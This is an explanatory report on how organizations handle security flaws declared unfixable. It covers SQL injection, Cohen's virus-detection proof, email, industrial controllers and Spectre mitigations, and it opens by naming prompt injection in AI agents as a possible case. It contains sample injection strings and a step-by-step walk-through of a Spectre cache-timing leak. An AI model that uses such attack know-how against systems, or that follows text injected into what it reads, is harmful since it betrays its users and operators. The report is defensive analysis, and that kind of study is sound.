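# How organizations respond when a security flaw is declared unfixable

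## Fixing a flaw, reducing its risk, and three ways to respond

A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a weakness in a computer system that lets an attacker do something the system's owner did not intend, such as read other people's records or take over a machine. Most flaws are mistakes in a single product. Someone reports the mistake, the vendor corrects it in an update, and customers install the update. Sometimes, though, researchers find a weakness in the design of a whole class of systems and conclude that no update will remove it. They have said versions of this about processors that run instructions before it is clear whether a program needs them, an email protocol that accepted any sender's name, office documents that contain programs, and industrial controllers that carry out any command they receive. Some now say the same about AI agents (systems built on a language model that use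 tools to act) because of prompt injection, in which text in a web page, file or email makes the model act against the wishes of its user or operator.

An organization that depends on such a system, or wants to, has to decide what to do with it while the flaw remains. Comparing those decisions requires a few terms, which are easiest to learn from SQL injection, a flaw that can be fixed.

### How SQL injection works

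Many programs use a language called SQL to send commands to a database. Suppose a website shows customers their account balance. The unsafe version of the program builds its query by joining strings of SQL that the programmer wrote, whatever the visitor typed as a name, and a closing quotation mark.

```
"SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = '" + name + "'"
```

A visitor who types `tom` gets Tom's balance. The foundation OWASP, which publishes security guidance for developers, gives a less innocent input in OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*: `tom' or '1'='1`. Joined into the query above, it produces this:

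```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom' or '1'='1'
```

The quotation mark after "tom" ends the name early, so the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the condition holds for every row, and the database returns everybody's balance. The database is working correctly, but it received a single string of text with nothing to mark which characters came from the programmer and which from the visitor.

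A parameterized query keeps the two apart:

```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?
```

The programmer first defines the whole command, with a placeholder for the name, and the program passes the name separately as a parameter. If a visitor now types `tom' or '1'='1`, the database looks for a customer whose name is that entire string and finds none. More sophisticated inputs also fail, because the database never interprets the input as SQL.

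The guarantee covers only queries written this way. A placeholder can stand for a value but not for the name of a table or column. When those names need to vary, OWASP advises programmers to redesign the query or have the program choose from a fixed list of permitted names.

### Fixes, mitigations and what remains

A fix removes the cause of a flaw, so that no input can exploit it. For example, SQL injection comes from mixing commands and data in one string, and parameterized queries fix it by keeping the two separate. A mitigation makes a flaw harder to exploit or less harmful but leaves its cause in place.

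One old mitigation for SQL injection is escaping, in which the program still joins strings but first alters any characters that could do damage. Typically it doubles each quotation mark so that the database treats it as an ordinary character. Escaping stops the attack on Tom's account, but the pseudonymous hacker rain.forest.puppy (1998) got around it, as described in *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*, an article in the hacker magazine Phrack that contains an early public description of SQL injection. Certain Microsoft web files doubled quotation marks automatically. SQL puts quotation marks around text but not around numbers, so rain.forest.puppy targeted a field that held phone numbers. The extra command didn't need to break out of quotation marks there, so doubling them did not stop it.

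Security researchers use the term "adaptive attacker" for someone who studies a defence and changes the attack to suit it. Testing a new filter against last year's attacks shows little about how it will fare against a person who has read its source code. This is why OWASP labels escaping "strongly discouraged" and does not guarantee that it will stop every injection. In a 2024 alert to software makers, *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI similarly said that cleaning up input may stop some attacks but is brittle, hard to enforce at scale and often possible to bypass.

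Other mitigations limit what an attack can reach once it gets through. OWASP recommends giving each program's database account only the rights it needs. A login page has to read usernames and passwords but never has to change them, so its account should not have the right to change them, and an attacker who gets in through the page won't have that right either. This limit is more reliable than a filter because it holds however the attacker words the input, but the attacker can still read the passwords.

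Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the mitigations. A fix brings the residual risk from a flaw close to zero, but if programmers have only mitigations, somebody has to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. David C uses the term in this sense for prompt injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In his view, no product can fully remove prompt injection.

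Security writers do not distinguish "fix" from "mitigation" as strictly as this report does. CISA and the FBI call parameterized queries a mitigation, and David C writes that SQL injection can be "properly mitigated". In this report's terms, both are describing a fix. So when a vendor announces a mitigation, readers need to find out whether it removes the flaw's cause.

A trust boundary is the line in a system across which data or commands are not trusted without a check. MITRE, the US nonprofit that maintains the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, describes it as a line drawn through a program, with untrusted data on one side and data assumed to be trustworthy on the other. On the account-balance page, the line runs between the web form and the SQL command. Joining strings removes this boundary. The placeholder can restore it because SQL commands and SQL data are different things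 to a database, and a programmer can always specify which is which.

### Why a known fix was not enough

The fix for SQL injection is about as old as its public description. In the same 1998 article, rain.forest.puppy wrote that the best protection was to keep raw SQL out of web applications and pass user input as parameters to stored procedures in the database. According to the article, a colleague had already reported the flaw to Microsoft, which replied that it was not a problem. Just over a year later, in *How I hacked PacketStorm*, rain forest puppy (2000) described using SQL to attack the forum software wwwthreads.

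In 2004, the widely used database MySQL introduced prepared statements, the feature behind parameterized queries. CISA and the FBI note that others in the field were calling the flaw "unforgivable" by 2007. The label comes from a MITRE report on flaws that stem from a well-documented mistake and are open to an obvious attack that takes no skill.

According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010. That would put the peak about twelve years after rain.forest.puppy published the advice and six years after MySQL made it easy to follow. By then SQL had become a core part of many websites, and few of those sites were protected. It took a decade of compromises and data leaks to bring about better defaults and approaches.

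Part of the delay comes from the installed base, the systems already in use, which still contain the flaw after a better design exists. A new database feature does not fix a website whose programmers built queries by joining strings in 1999; someone has to find those queries and rewrite them. But manufacturers also kept putting the flaw into new products, which CISA and the FBI blame on developers' inattention. Their remedy does not rely on developers becoming more attentive. They ask manufacturers to supply programming libraries that use the secure method by default, and to check for unsafe queries whenever a programmer submits code.

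Sources differ on how common SQL injection still is. In December 2025, David C wrote that it is now rarely seen in websites. That same month, MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranked it second, up from third the year before. These can both be right, because MITRE's ranking reflects the flaws that people found and reported, not the share of websites that have one. It draws on 39,080 published vulnerability records, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025). OWASP does look at that share, using data on more than 2.8 million applications. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) moved injection flaws as a group from third place to fifth, and describes SQL injection as low in frequency and high in impact. Most likely, the typical website no longer has the flaw, but enough software still does to keep attackers interested.

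A single case can do widespread harm. In 2023, 19 years after MySQL added prepared statements, the criminal group Cl0p used SQL injection to steal data through a file-transfer product made by Progress Software. The security firm Emsisoft counted 2,769 affected organizations and almost 95 million affected people, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024).

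CISA's August 2026 review found that 41.5% of the entries in its catalogue of flaws known to be under attack belong to "stubborn" types, which have made MITRE's top 25 nearly every year since 2019 (reported in Zorz, 2026, *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*). CISA attributes their persistence to organizational culture rather than technical difficulty. The agency has an interest in this conclusion because it has campaigned for years to make manufacturers take more responsibility, but the history of SQL injection supports the conclusion.

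In the spring of 2026, a flaw in LiteLLM, an open-source gateway through which companies route their requests to AI models, received both a mitigation and a fix in the same month. The security firm Bishop Fox's *CVE-2026-42208* found that almost every raw database query in the gateway's code was parameterized. The exception was a query used to check access keys, which let an attacker with no account get at the database. As a mitigation for customers who could not upgrade at once, the public advisory suggested turning on a setting that disables certain error logs, which blocked one of two routes to the faulty query. The fix, released in a new version, put a placeholder in the query itself and closed both routes.

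In *Security Update*, LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, and chief technology officer, Jaffer, stress that the company released the corrected version before it published the advisory. Bishop Fox dates the release to April 18 and the advisory to April 25. Attackers were exploiting the flaw about 36 hours after the advisory appeared, and every gateway that had not been upgraded by then was still exposed. Upgrading could not undo leaks that had already happened, so Bishop Fox also advised operators to replace every access key that had been active during the vulnerable period.

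### Stop, restrict, or go ahead with mitigations

When a flaw has no fix, or none yet, an organization can respond in three ways. It can stop, either by not deploying the system or by withdrawing it. For example, a company that cannot secure its gateway might switch it off. It can restrict who may use the system or what the system may do. A firm might let an AI assistant read email from strangers but give it no access to privileged tools, as David C recommends. Or it can go ahead with mitigations, deploying the system broadly while taking measures to reduce the risk. A shop might keep its old website open, even though the site still builds queries by joining strings, and add a filter that blocks suspicious input.

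The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides the options slightly differently in its *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*. *A Deep Dive into NIST Patch Management*, a summary by the software vendor SecPod, lists four: accept the risk, mitigate it, transfer it (usually to an insurer) or avoid it by uninstalling the software or removing the device. Avoiding is the same as stopping. Transferring changes who pays but leaves the system as it was. Restricting would fall under mitigation, but it deserves its own heading because it removes some of a product's features, which a good filter does not do. Users who miss those features will press to have them back. Many organizations both filter and restrict, so it is useful to ask which measure they rely on more.

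Two organizations can face the same flaw and sensibly choose different responses. A hobby forum and a hospital may run the same database software, but a leak of the hospital's records would do far more harm, and the hospital may find it far harder to go a week without the system. David C applies this reasoning to language models, writing that a system may not be a good use for one if its security cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The test applies to a particular use, so an organization can reject a technology for one job and adopt it for another.

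The options also depend on whether an organization is the product's vendor, its operator (the organization that runs it) or a regulator. A vendor can change the design and decide what customers get by default, though it may bear little of the loss from a flaw. CISA and the FBI complain that customers, the economy and national security bear "the brunt" of vendors' decisions to leave security out. An operator can rarely redesign the product, but it can upgrade it, restrict what it can reach, or turn it off. A regulator can only set rules for those under its authority.

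All three had a part in the LiteLLM case. The vendor issued the fix, and operators had to install it. NIST's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail* records that CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on May 8 and set a deadline of May 11 to apply the vendor's mitigations or, if there were none, to stop using the product. CISA's deadlines bind federal civilian agencies, but a private company with the same gateway could lawfully have ignored this one. Similarly, CISA and the FBI could only urge manufacturers to review their code in their 2024 alert. The agencies had an easy choice because a corrected version had been out for three weeks. The same order would be much harder to follow for a flaw with no fix, because the vendor could offer only mitigations and each agency would have to judge whether they were good enough to keep the system running.

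## What it means to call a flaw unfixable

CISA could order agencies to update LiteLLM because a corrected version existed. When experts say that no corrected version of a system will ever come, they may be making any of four claims:

1. A mathematical proof rules out a perfect defence.
2. The flaw comes with a function that people want, so removing one removes the other.
3. The design lacks a trust boundary, and adding one would mean replacing the design.
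4. A fix exists, but the installed base cannot take it.

People often confuse the different reasons for calling a flaw unfixable, and some are more final than others. A flaw is unfixable in principle if removing it would mean giving up something the system exists to do. A missing trust boundary or a large installed base can make a fix slow and expensive, but enough time and money would overcome either. SQL injection in old websites, for example, was an installed-base problem.

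Even a mathematical proof that a flaw is unfixable may apply to only one type of defence, as a famous proof about computer viruses does.

### Cohen's proof that no program can detect every virus

The computer scientist Fred Cohen gave the proof in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) and again in *Computer Viruses* (1987), a journal article that also reports experiments. Cohen defines a virus as any program that can infect others by inserting its own code into them, either unchanged or altered.

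Suppose someone has written a perfect virus detector, D. It accepts any program as input, always finishes, and always returns the right answer, either "virus" or "not a virus". A virus writer with a copy of D can now write the following program (simplified from Cohen's version):

```
program contradictory-virus:
    if D(contradictory-virus) = "not a virus":
        infect another program
    otherwise:
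        infect nothing
```

Suppose D is a perfect virus detector. A program can run D on its own code and then do the opposite of what D predicts. If D returns "virus", the program infects nothing, so it is not a virus. If D returns "not a virus", the program infects another program, so it is a virus. D is wrong in both cases, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

Improving D does not help. Its maker could add a special rule for this one program, but the virus writer could then build a new program around the new detector.

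Cohen argues that detecting viruses by watching what programs do is difficult for the same reason as detecting them by examining code. A compiler, which turns a programmer's source code into a program the computer can run, fits Cohen's definition of a virus when it compiles a new version of itself, although this is legitimate work. It compiles itself only when it receives certain inputs, so an observer would have to recognize those inputs by examining them, and the proof rules out doing that perfectly.

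Evans reaches the same result another way in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*. For any program P, he constructs a new program that runs P and then infects a file. P's own changes go to temporary copies of files, so P itself infects nothing, and the new program is a virus only if P eventually finishes. A perfect virus detector could therefore determine whether any given program will finish, which Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do. Similar arguments apply to almost any other behaviour, so a perfect detector for a broader category of malicious software is also impossible.

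### What the proof leaves open

The proof shows that every detector gets some program wrong, but not that it gets many wrong, or any that people are likely to encounter. As Evans explains, antivirus companies choose a balance between false alarms, which annoy customers, and missed viruses. Cohen likewise suggested that users might accept both kinds of error to catch many viruses.

Catching a particular virus can be easy. The sample virus in Cohen's article puts the line 1234567 at the start of every program it infects, so that it can recognize those programs later. A detector can look for the same line. An adaptive attacker who learns of this will change the line to 123456, and the detector's maker will have to respond. Neither side wins permanently, but the detector may still stop many infections.

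The proof also assumes a computer with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. In theory, one could simulate a program on a finite machine until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state, which would mean it repeats forever. This method is impractical because, according to Evans, even the simplest computer on sale has more possible states than the known universe has atoms.

Another approach is to limit what programs can do instead of classifying them. Redirecting every program's changes to temporary files prevents infection, but it also stops useful programs from saving their work. A more selective system could allow some changes and block others. Evans sees no theoretical reason why such a system could not be perfect, though somebody would have to define harmful behaviour precisely enough to leave useful behaviour alone. This is compatible with Cohen's argument about compilers,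 which concerns whether an observer can always tell that a program is a virus. A blocking system only has to detect a forbidden action when a program attempts it.

The theorem does not apply to a system that runs no foreign programs. Cohen describes two ways to build such a system. One is to isolate it so that nothing from outside gets in. The other is to let information in but restrict what the system can do with it. For example, if a mail system can only display messages, no message can infect it.

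A virus detector is a mitigation, and the theorem shows that it can never be perfect. Isolation would fix the flaw, but it would prevent people from sharing programs. Cohen calls it "usually an unacceptable solution" and concludes that sharing and protection from viruses may be impossible to reconcile. That conclusion depends on how much people value sharing, which the theorem cannot establish.

The theorem also doesn't show how dangerous viruses are, so Cohen had to run experiments to find out. In November 1983, with the administrators' permission, Cohen hid a virus in a new program on a shared Unix computer and announced it on the system's bulletin board as a new program. In each of five attacks, Cohen gained full control of the system in under an hour, averaging under 30 minutes. The administrators then banned all further security experiments on the system, including some that might have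 made it safer.

### What experts claimed about four systems

Experts claimed that the flaw in processors is tied to something users want, speed. Fast processors guess which instructions a program will need next and run them early. *Spectre Attacks* (2018) shows that an attacker can use this technique to extract secrets. In *Spectre is here to stay* (2019), Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues write that the leaks are "not mere bugs" but lie at the foundation of optimization.

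Attackers write macro viruses in the language that office software provides for macros, the small programs inside documents that automate users' work. Some antivirus makers believed that these viruses could spread only through macros that run automatically when someone opens or closes a document. Bontchev calls this an illusion in *Possible Macro Virus Attacks and How to Prevent Them*. Turning off automatic macros would therefore not have removed the flaw.

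Email's main problem is that it lacks a trust boundary. *RFC 5321* (Klensin, 2008), the specification of the mail protocol SMTP, calls SMTP mail "inherently insecure" because even fairly casual users can make a message appear to come from someone else.

Industrial controllers, the small computers that operate pumps, valves and motors, have the same problem. Peterson writes in *Insecure By Design* (2013) that almost all of them cannot verify who sent a command, even one to replace the controller's software. In an interview with the R Street Institute, Peterson added that everything an attacker would want is "a documented feature" of the system. An attacker who can reach the controller needs engineering knowledge but no hacking skill.

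No single claim fully covers both email and controllers, however. Email's flaw comes with a function people want. Klensin also calls it "largely misguided" to make it harder for people to send mail under an address other than their own, since an assistant may have good reason to write on a manager's behalf. A draft of the next version, the IETF's *SMTP* (2025), keeps that passage. Email is also hard to change because so many systems already use it. An article in the magazine ACM Queue warned that with hundreds of millions of mail programs and servers in use, a change that broke them would be disastrous. Some servers still lacked a 1993 change to the protocol more than a decade later.

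Part of the fix for controllers already exists. Peterson (2025), in *OT Is the Venice of Security Infrastructure*, notes that several industrial protocols now have versions that check who sent a command. (OT, or operational technology, means the computers that run physical equipment.) Vendors report that only a tiny percentage of new projects choose these versions. A new plant has no old controllers of its own, so old equipment can't fully explain the low adoption. An operator who says controllers are unfixable may mean only that nobody is willing to pay for the secure version and the work of running it.

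### From "unfixable" to "do not deploy"

Some people go straight from "this flaw cannot be fixed" to "nobody should deploy this system". Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. No fix preserves the function that people want.
2. Mitigations leave a risk that attackers will reach.
3. The expected loss exceeds the benefit.
4. Not deploying is a real option.

The first premise doesn't establish the conclusion by itself. Suppose a company could save $300,000 a year by using a system with an unfixable flaw. With mitigations in place, it expects one successful attack every ten years, at a cost of $500,000. The expected loss is $50,000 a year, so deploying the system leaves the company $250,000 a year ahead. Premises 1 and 2 are both true here, but the conclusion is false. If an attack exploiting the same unfixable flaw would cost $5 million, the expected loss would be $500,000 a year,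 and the company should not deploy the system.

Cohen held that every general-purpose system then in use was open to at least limited attack by viruses, but did not recommend that people stop sharing programs.

Each of the premises can also be challenged. The best objection to premise 1 is that the function people want may be narrower than the function that carries the flaw. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Microsoft Office Macro Security* (2021) rates turning off macros for everyone without a demonstrated business need as having a very high security benefit and a low impact on the business. Those users lose a function they were not using. Premise 1 may still be true for an accountant who depends on macros, but the argument now covers far fewer people.

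Sometimes a system can also keep the function and move its trust boundary. Mcilroy and colleagues found that a web page's code could read anything in the memory it shared with other code, and they knew of no software measure that would fully prevent this. The Chrome browser therefore began to keep secrets apart by using separate processes, each with its own memory. This is strictly a mitigation, since the processors still execute instructions speculatively, but it preserved what users wanted from the browser.

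Attackers may leave a known flaw alone for a long time. Peterson (2022), in *Will CISA Recommend Securing ICS*, wrote that the weakness of industrial controllers had been known for more than 20 years and that society had been "lucky" not to see it exploited more often. Operators who had shut down their plants two decades earlier would have given up a great deal to avoid attacks that mostly didn't come.

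A period without reported attacks is weak evidence of safety. In an early 2018 alert about the processor flaws, CCIRC, the Canadian government's cyber incident response centre, reported no confirmed attacks. It also warned that an attack would leave no traces, so one would expect few confirmations whether or not attacks were happening. A tool made for attacking controllers did eventually appear. In *And Still Awaiting Calls To Replace Unauthenticated Protocols*, Peterson describes FrostyGoop, malicious software that sends controllers ordinary, correctly formed commands and exploits no bug.

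Premise 3 is hard to establish because stopping causes losses of its own. Many controllers have a physical key switch. In the "run" position, nobody can change the controller's program remotely. In the "remote" position, an engineer can change it, and so can any attacker who reaches the device. But if the key is set to "run" and something breaks at a remote site, the operator has to send an employee out to turn it. Peterson acknowledges that taking such features away makes it riskier to respond to operational problems. A fair comparison has to count that risk alongside the risk of an attack, which requires estimating how often attacks will happen. For a flaw that attackers have rarely used, any estimate is largely guesswork.

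Peterson doesn't think operators need to stop using the controllers immediately, but in the same article he advises them to plan to replace the controllers within one to three years, because an attacker who reaches one can take it over completely.

Premise 4 fails when there is nothing to switch to. In January 2018, the US government-sponsored CERT team at Carnegie Mellon University advised that "fully removing the vulnerability requires replacing vulnerable CPU hardware". It dropped the advice a day later, according to VentureBeat's *Only way to fix Meltdown and Spectre vulnerabilities is to replace CPU* (2018). CERT said its understanding of the flaws was developing quickly. VentureBeat suggested a simpler possible explanation, that nobody was making a processor without the flaw. Peterson describes a similar case, in which a client that cared about security had only insecure models to choose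 from when it replaced its controllers in 2009.

Doing without a system is more plausible when an organization has not yet adopted it. A company that has managed without a product until now can usually manage for another year, but a utility that already depends on its controllers would have to find another way to run its pumps.

Even if all four premises are true of a broad deployment, they may not be true of a restricted one. Peterson mentions a firewall that lets people read data from a controller but blocks every command to change anything. Staff in the control room can still watch a tank's temperature, but neither they nor an attacker on the far side of the firewall can adjust it through the firewall. This restriction gives up some of the benefit and removes much of the possible loss, so the comparison in premise 3 has to be redone. To show that an organization should not deploy a system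 at all, the argument has to hold for restricted deployments too.

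## Spectre: processors stayed in use and software moved its boundaries

When researchers published Spectre in January 2018, the flaw was already in the processors of billions of devices, and there was no general move to stop using those processors. Processor makers, operating system developers and browser makers released mitigations instead. One of the most effective moved secrets to where the leak could not expose them, without fixing the leak itself.

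### How a wrong guess leaks a secret

Fetching a value from main memory can take a processor several hundred clock cycles. To avoid much of this wait, the processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. It also executes speculatively. When a program reaches an "if" whose condition depends on a value that hasn't arrived, the processor predicts the outcome from earlier runs and carries on. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results and takes the other path.

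Variant 1 of Spectre needs only two lines of code in the victim's program. This example comes from *Spectre Attacks*:

```
if (x < array1_size)
    y = array2[array1[x] * 256];
```

The first line is a bounds check, which makes sure that the program reads only entries belonging to `array1`. Suppose `array1` has 16 entries, and a secret byte with the value 75 happens to lie in memory where entry 1,000 would be. An attacker who can choose `x` proceeds like this:

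1. The attacker runs the code repeatedly with values of `x` below 16, so the processor learns to expect that the check will pass.
2. The attacker clears `array1_size` and `array2` from the cache. The processor will now have to wait to find out how long `array1` is.
3. The attacker runs the code with `x` set to 1,000. While it waits, the processor predicts that the check will pass, reads the secret 75, multiplies it by 256 and fetches entry 19,200 of `array2`, which puts that entry in the cache.
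4. The length arrives. Since 1,000 is not less than 16, the processor discards its results, and `y` never changes. Entry 19,200 stays in the cache.
5. The attacker times a read of each of the 256 entries that a byte could have pointed to. Entry 19,200 comes back much faster than the others, and 19,200 divided by 256 is 75.

Repeating this for other values of `x` reveals the rest of the program's memory, one byte at a time. The bounds check is correct, so a programmer who inspects the two lines will find no mistake. Processor designers had assumed that a discarded guess had no effect on security.

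The researchers also wrote a version in JavaScript, the language of web pages, that read the memory of the browser process running it. Variant 2 exploits a different prediction. Programs often look up the address of their next instruction while running, and an attacker can train the processor to guess an address where the victim's own code will leak a secret.

### CERT's advice to replace the processor

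CERT briefly advised replacing the processor because it considered "CPU architecture design choices" the main cause of the flaw. A day later, it published a version that recommended software updates because they "mitigate these attacks". An Intel spokeswoman told VentureBeat about the change and said CERT had corrected some inaccuracies. CERT then described the cause as a complex interaction between hardware and operating systems.

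That is a softer diagnosis than the first one, but CERT did not claim that updates would remove the cause. Neither did Intel, which wrote only that patches would "mitigate" the three known variants. CISA's US government alert, *Meltdown and Spectre Side-Channel Vulnerability Guidance*, still attributed Spectre to the processor's architecture and called it "not easily patched", though also harder to exploit. Microsoft's first Windows 7 patches for the vulnerabilities contained a new flaw that could let an ordinary program read and write the operating system's protected memory, and Microsoft had to issue another update.

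The third variant was Meltdown, a related flaw that researchers disclosed on the same day. It let programs read the operating system's memory on Intel processors. According to *Fix Spectre in Hardware!* (Ertl, 2023), manufacturers fixed Meltdown in new hardware fairly quickly, so buying a new computer eventually solved that problem. But in August 2023, Ertl wrote that even the latest speculating processors from every manufacturer were vulnerable to Spectre.

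### Why software could not keep secrets within one process

Operating systems give each running program, or process, its own memory. Within a process, the programming language often keeps one piece of code from reading another's data. A browser could run code from two websites in one process because JavaScript's checks stopped each site's code from reading the other's data. Those checks are mostly "if" statements like the one above, and a processor can guess their results and run the code that follows before the checks finish.

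To test how far an attacker could go, Mcilroy and colleagues, who worked on Chrome's JavaScript engine at Google, built a "universal read gadget", a routine that can read the data at any address in the process's memory. They also found many ordinary language features that could be used to build one, so removing a single feature would not have helped.

They then considered three kinds of software defence:

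- **Fences.** A fence is an instruction that makes the processor wait before it goes on. Programmers have to put one at every vulnerable place, and an attacker using variant 2 can make the processor jump past it.
- **Masking.** The program multiplies an array index by 1 if it is in bounds and by 0 if it is not. A wrong guess then reads entry 0, which is harmless. This works against variant 1 because it involves no prediction. In variant 4, however, the processor reads a memory location before an earlier instruction has finished overwriting it, and there is no bounds check to mask.
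- **Coarser clocks.** The attacker has to tell a fast read from a slow one, so a less precise clock might hide the difference. But the attacker can amplify the difference by repeating operations until even a coarse clock shows it.

These gaps led them to conclude that no known software defence was complete on current hardware.

A thorough defence against variant 1 alone was available, but it made programs much slower. Davoli, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), in *dfence*, cite overheads of about 300% for putting fences everywhere and about 150% for an extended form of load hardening, a more elaborate kind of masking. A job that took ten minutes would take forty with fences and twenty-five with hardening. Programmers can reduce the slowdown by protecting only the places an attacker could use, but Ertl points out that they have to find every such place, and check again whenever the program changes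 or a new variant appears.

Doing without speculation would reduce performance even more. On a typesetting benchmark, Ertl found that a speculating core was 3.3 times as fast as the fastest non-speculating core available, which was on the same small computer. One of Apple's cores was 7.8 times as fast. The faster cores also had higher clock speeds, so speculation doesn't explain the whole gap, but few customers would accept a slowdown close to that size. Ertl describes them as reasoning that their software has plenty of other vulnerabilities, so removing this one would not make them much safer.

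### Chrome's move to separate processes

Chrome's developers first limited the browser's clocks, temporarily removing some of the precise timers in its graphics interface and making another less precise. *Post-Spectre Threat Model Re-Think*, a document from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, explains why they expected little lasting benefit. Even listing all the clocks available to a web page was difficult, attackers could still use surprisingly coarse ones, and many legitimate applications needed precise ones.

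The developers then stopped trying to protect data within a process. They assumed that "any active code can read any data" in the same address space, meaning the memory a process can reach. But they could still control which data was there. Under Site Isolation, Chrome gives each website its own process, so a malicious page can read everything in its process, but a bank's page is in another one.

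Separating the pages was not enough, because a page can request files from other sites. An attacker's page could request a bank's data file as if it were an image, and the file would arrive in the attacker's process. Chrome therefore checks responses outside that process and tries to withhold other sites' web pages and data files. It has to let images and scripts through because ordinary websites depend on them.

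*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) reports that the change increased Chrome's memory use by 9–13% and page-loading time by less than 2.25%. This was far less overhead than fences or hardening imposed, but the implementation took almost 450,000 lines of code. Google's engineers had already begun the project to contain ordinary bugs in the browser's page-rendering code, and Spectre made it urgent. In May 2018, four months after the disclosure, they expected to turn it on by default for desktop users within the next version or two. Android users had to wait, partly because many phones did not have enough spare memory.

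Chrome also restricted some features, including shared memory between threads, which a page can use to build a very precise clock. The developers planned to offer shared memory only to pages that opted into stricter isolation, which would leave little data worth stealing in their processes.

### What Spook.js could still read

*Spook.js*, by Agarwal, O'Connell and colleagues, describes an attack that used gaps in Site Isolation's boundary to look for secrets. The attack ran in an ordinary web page on Chrome 89 and read about 500 bytes per second on Intel and Apple processors, with around 96% accuracy.

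Chrome defines a site by its registered domain name, so `store.example.com` and `corporate.example.com` can share a process. A stricter rule would have broken some websites, because up to 13.4% of page loads used a feature that relaxes the separation between such addresses. The researchers demonstrated the risk of this compromise at a university that let people publish personal pages on its domain. A malicious personal page could recover bank account numbers and pay information from the university's staff portal open in another tab. The attack also recovered credentials from Chrome's built-in password manager.

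Browser extensions also shared processes. The researchers turned Spook.js into an extension that asked for no permissions and used it to read a user's master password from LastPass, a password manager. Google responded by adding an option to keep extensions in separate processes.

In each case, Chrome had put the secret in the same process as the attacker's code, so the attack did not have to cross between processes. The remedy was to divide content among processes more strictly, as Google did for extensions. Doing the same for websites would have broken some pages or used more memory.

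### Cloudflare's choice to share processes

Cloudflare made the opposite choice from Chrome. Its Workers service runs customers' small programs on servers around the world, close to the people who use them. Starting a separate process for each program would slow the service down, so Cloudflare runs thousands of customers' programs in one process and relies on JavaScript's checks to keep them apart.

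Its engineers knew about Spectre and added mitigations. They froze the clock while a program was computing and banned multiple threads, which can serve as clocks. They also built a detector that monitors the processor's performance counters and moves any suspicious program into its own process. Researchers had demonstrated an attack that leaked two bits a minute. In designing the detector, the engineers assumed that an attack would be too slow to steal anything useful before it was detected.

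Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* that this assumption was wrong. The team, which included Cloudflare employees, attacked the live service but targeted only programs it had set up itself. The attack used messages from another machine or program as a clock. It kept a single run going for more than 20 hours by using a Cloudflare feature that gets around the usual 30-second limit. Handling all those messages also changed the performance counters enough to hide the attack from the detector. The attack stole a login token at up to 12 bits per second, 360 times the earlier rate.

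Cloudflare then improved the detector and limited which memory addresses a program could reach by speculation. It also began using a processor feature that locks each customer's memory with a separate key. This added a hardware boundary to the earlier measures, which had made the attack slower and easier to spot, but Cloudflare still did not run every customer in a separate process.

### Attacks across processes and virtual machines

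Chrome's approach works only if one process cannot read another's memory. Its developers left that protection to processor makers and operating systems, whose defences against variant 2 have failed repeatedly. In *TONTOU*, Trujillo and Yan describe these failures on AMD processors. Linux first replaced the vulnerable jumps with a sequence of instructions called a retpoline. The Retbleed attack got around it, so AMD recommended a different sequence. After the Inception attack defeated that one, AMD replaced it with a third, which cleans the processor's predictions immediately before each use.

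In 2026, Trujillo and Yan got past the third defense, which cleans the processor's predictions before they are used. There is always a gap between the cleaning and the use, and on AMD processors it is two instructions long. An ordinary program can set a timer that interrupts the processor, and the researchers timed an interrupt to land in that gap, where it corrupted the predictions again. On an AMD Zen 2 machine, this let them read the operating system's memory at 5.47 bytes per second. In five of ten attempts, they found the file that holds the scrambled root password.

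AMD responded with a patch. Intel confirmed the behaviour and paid the researchers a bounty but didn't consider a mitigation necessary, because whether an attacker could exploit it in practice "depends on many factors". Arm said it does not actively protect against this kind of leak. Intel's position is easier to defend than it may sound, since the researchers caused wrong predictions on Intel's processors but built their complete attack only on AMD's. Blocking interrupts during the gap would add protection but would probably slow computers too much to be practical, according to MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses*.

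Cloud providers rely on a similar boundary when they rent virtual machines, simulated computers that share one physical machine. SecurityWeek's *VMScape* describes an attack by researchers at ETH Zurich in which a customer's virtual machine reads data from the software that runs it. The attack leaked 32 bytes per second on an AMD Zen 4 processor and extracted a disk encryption key within 1,092 seconds (about 18 minutes). The researchers reported it in June 2025, and developers of the major Linux distributions released patches. The fix clears the processor's predictions each time control passes from a virtual machine to the software that runs it.

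Wikner (2024), in *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation*, found that a bug on some Intel processors caused an instruction made for clearing predictions to leave certain predictions in place.

New variants were still appearing in late 2026. In September, *Branch Target Reuse* (2026), by the Amsterdam research group VUSec, described an attack on software that generates machine code as it runs, as browsers and the Linux kernel do. The processor may keep a prediction for code that no longer exists and apply it to whatever now occupies the same memory. VUSec built two working attacks on Linux. OpenNET's *BTR* (2026) gives their speed on an Intel machine as 8 bytes per second, enough to recover the scrambled root password in three to five minutes.

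### Older limits on slow leaks

These rates look tiny next to an ordinary internet connection. The question of whether a slow leak is tolerable is much older than Spectre. In 1973, the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the confinement problem, which is how to stop a program that handles someone's private data from passing it to anyone else. Blocking files and messages is not enough, because the program could still signal through what Lampson called a covert channel, for example by making the whole computer run slower or faster.

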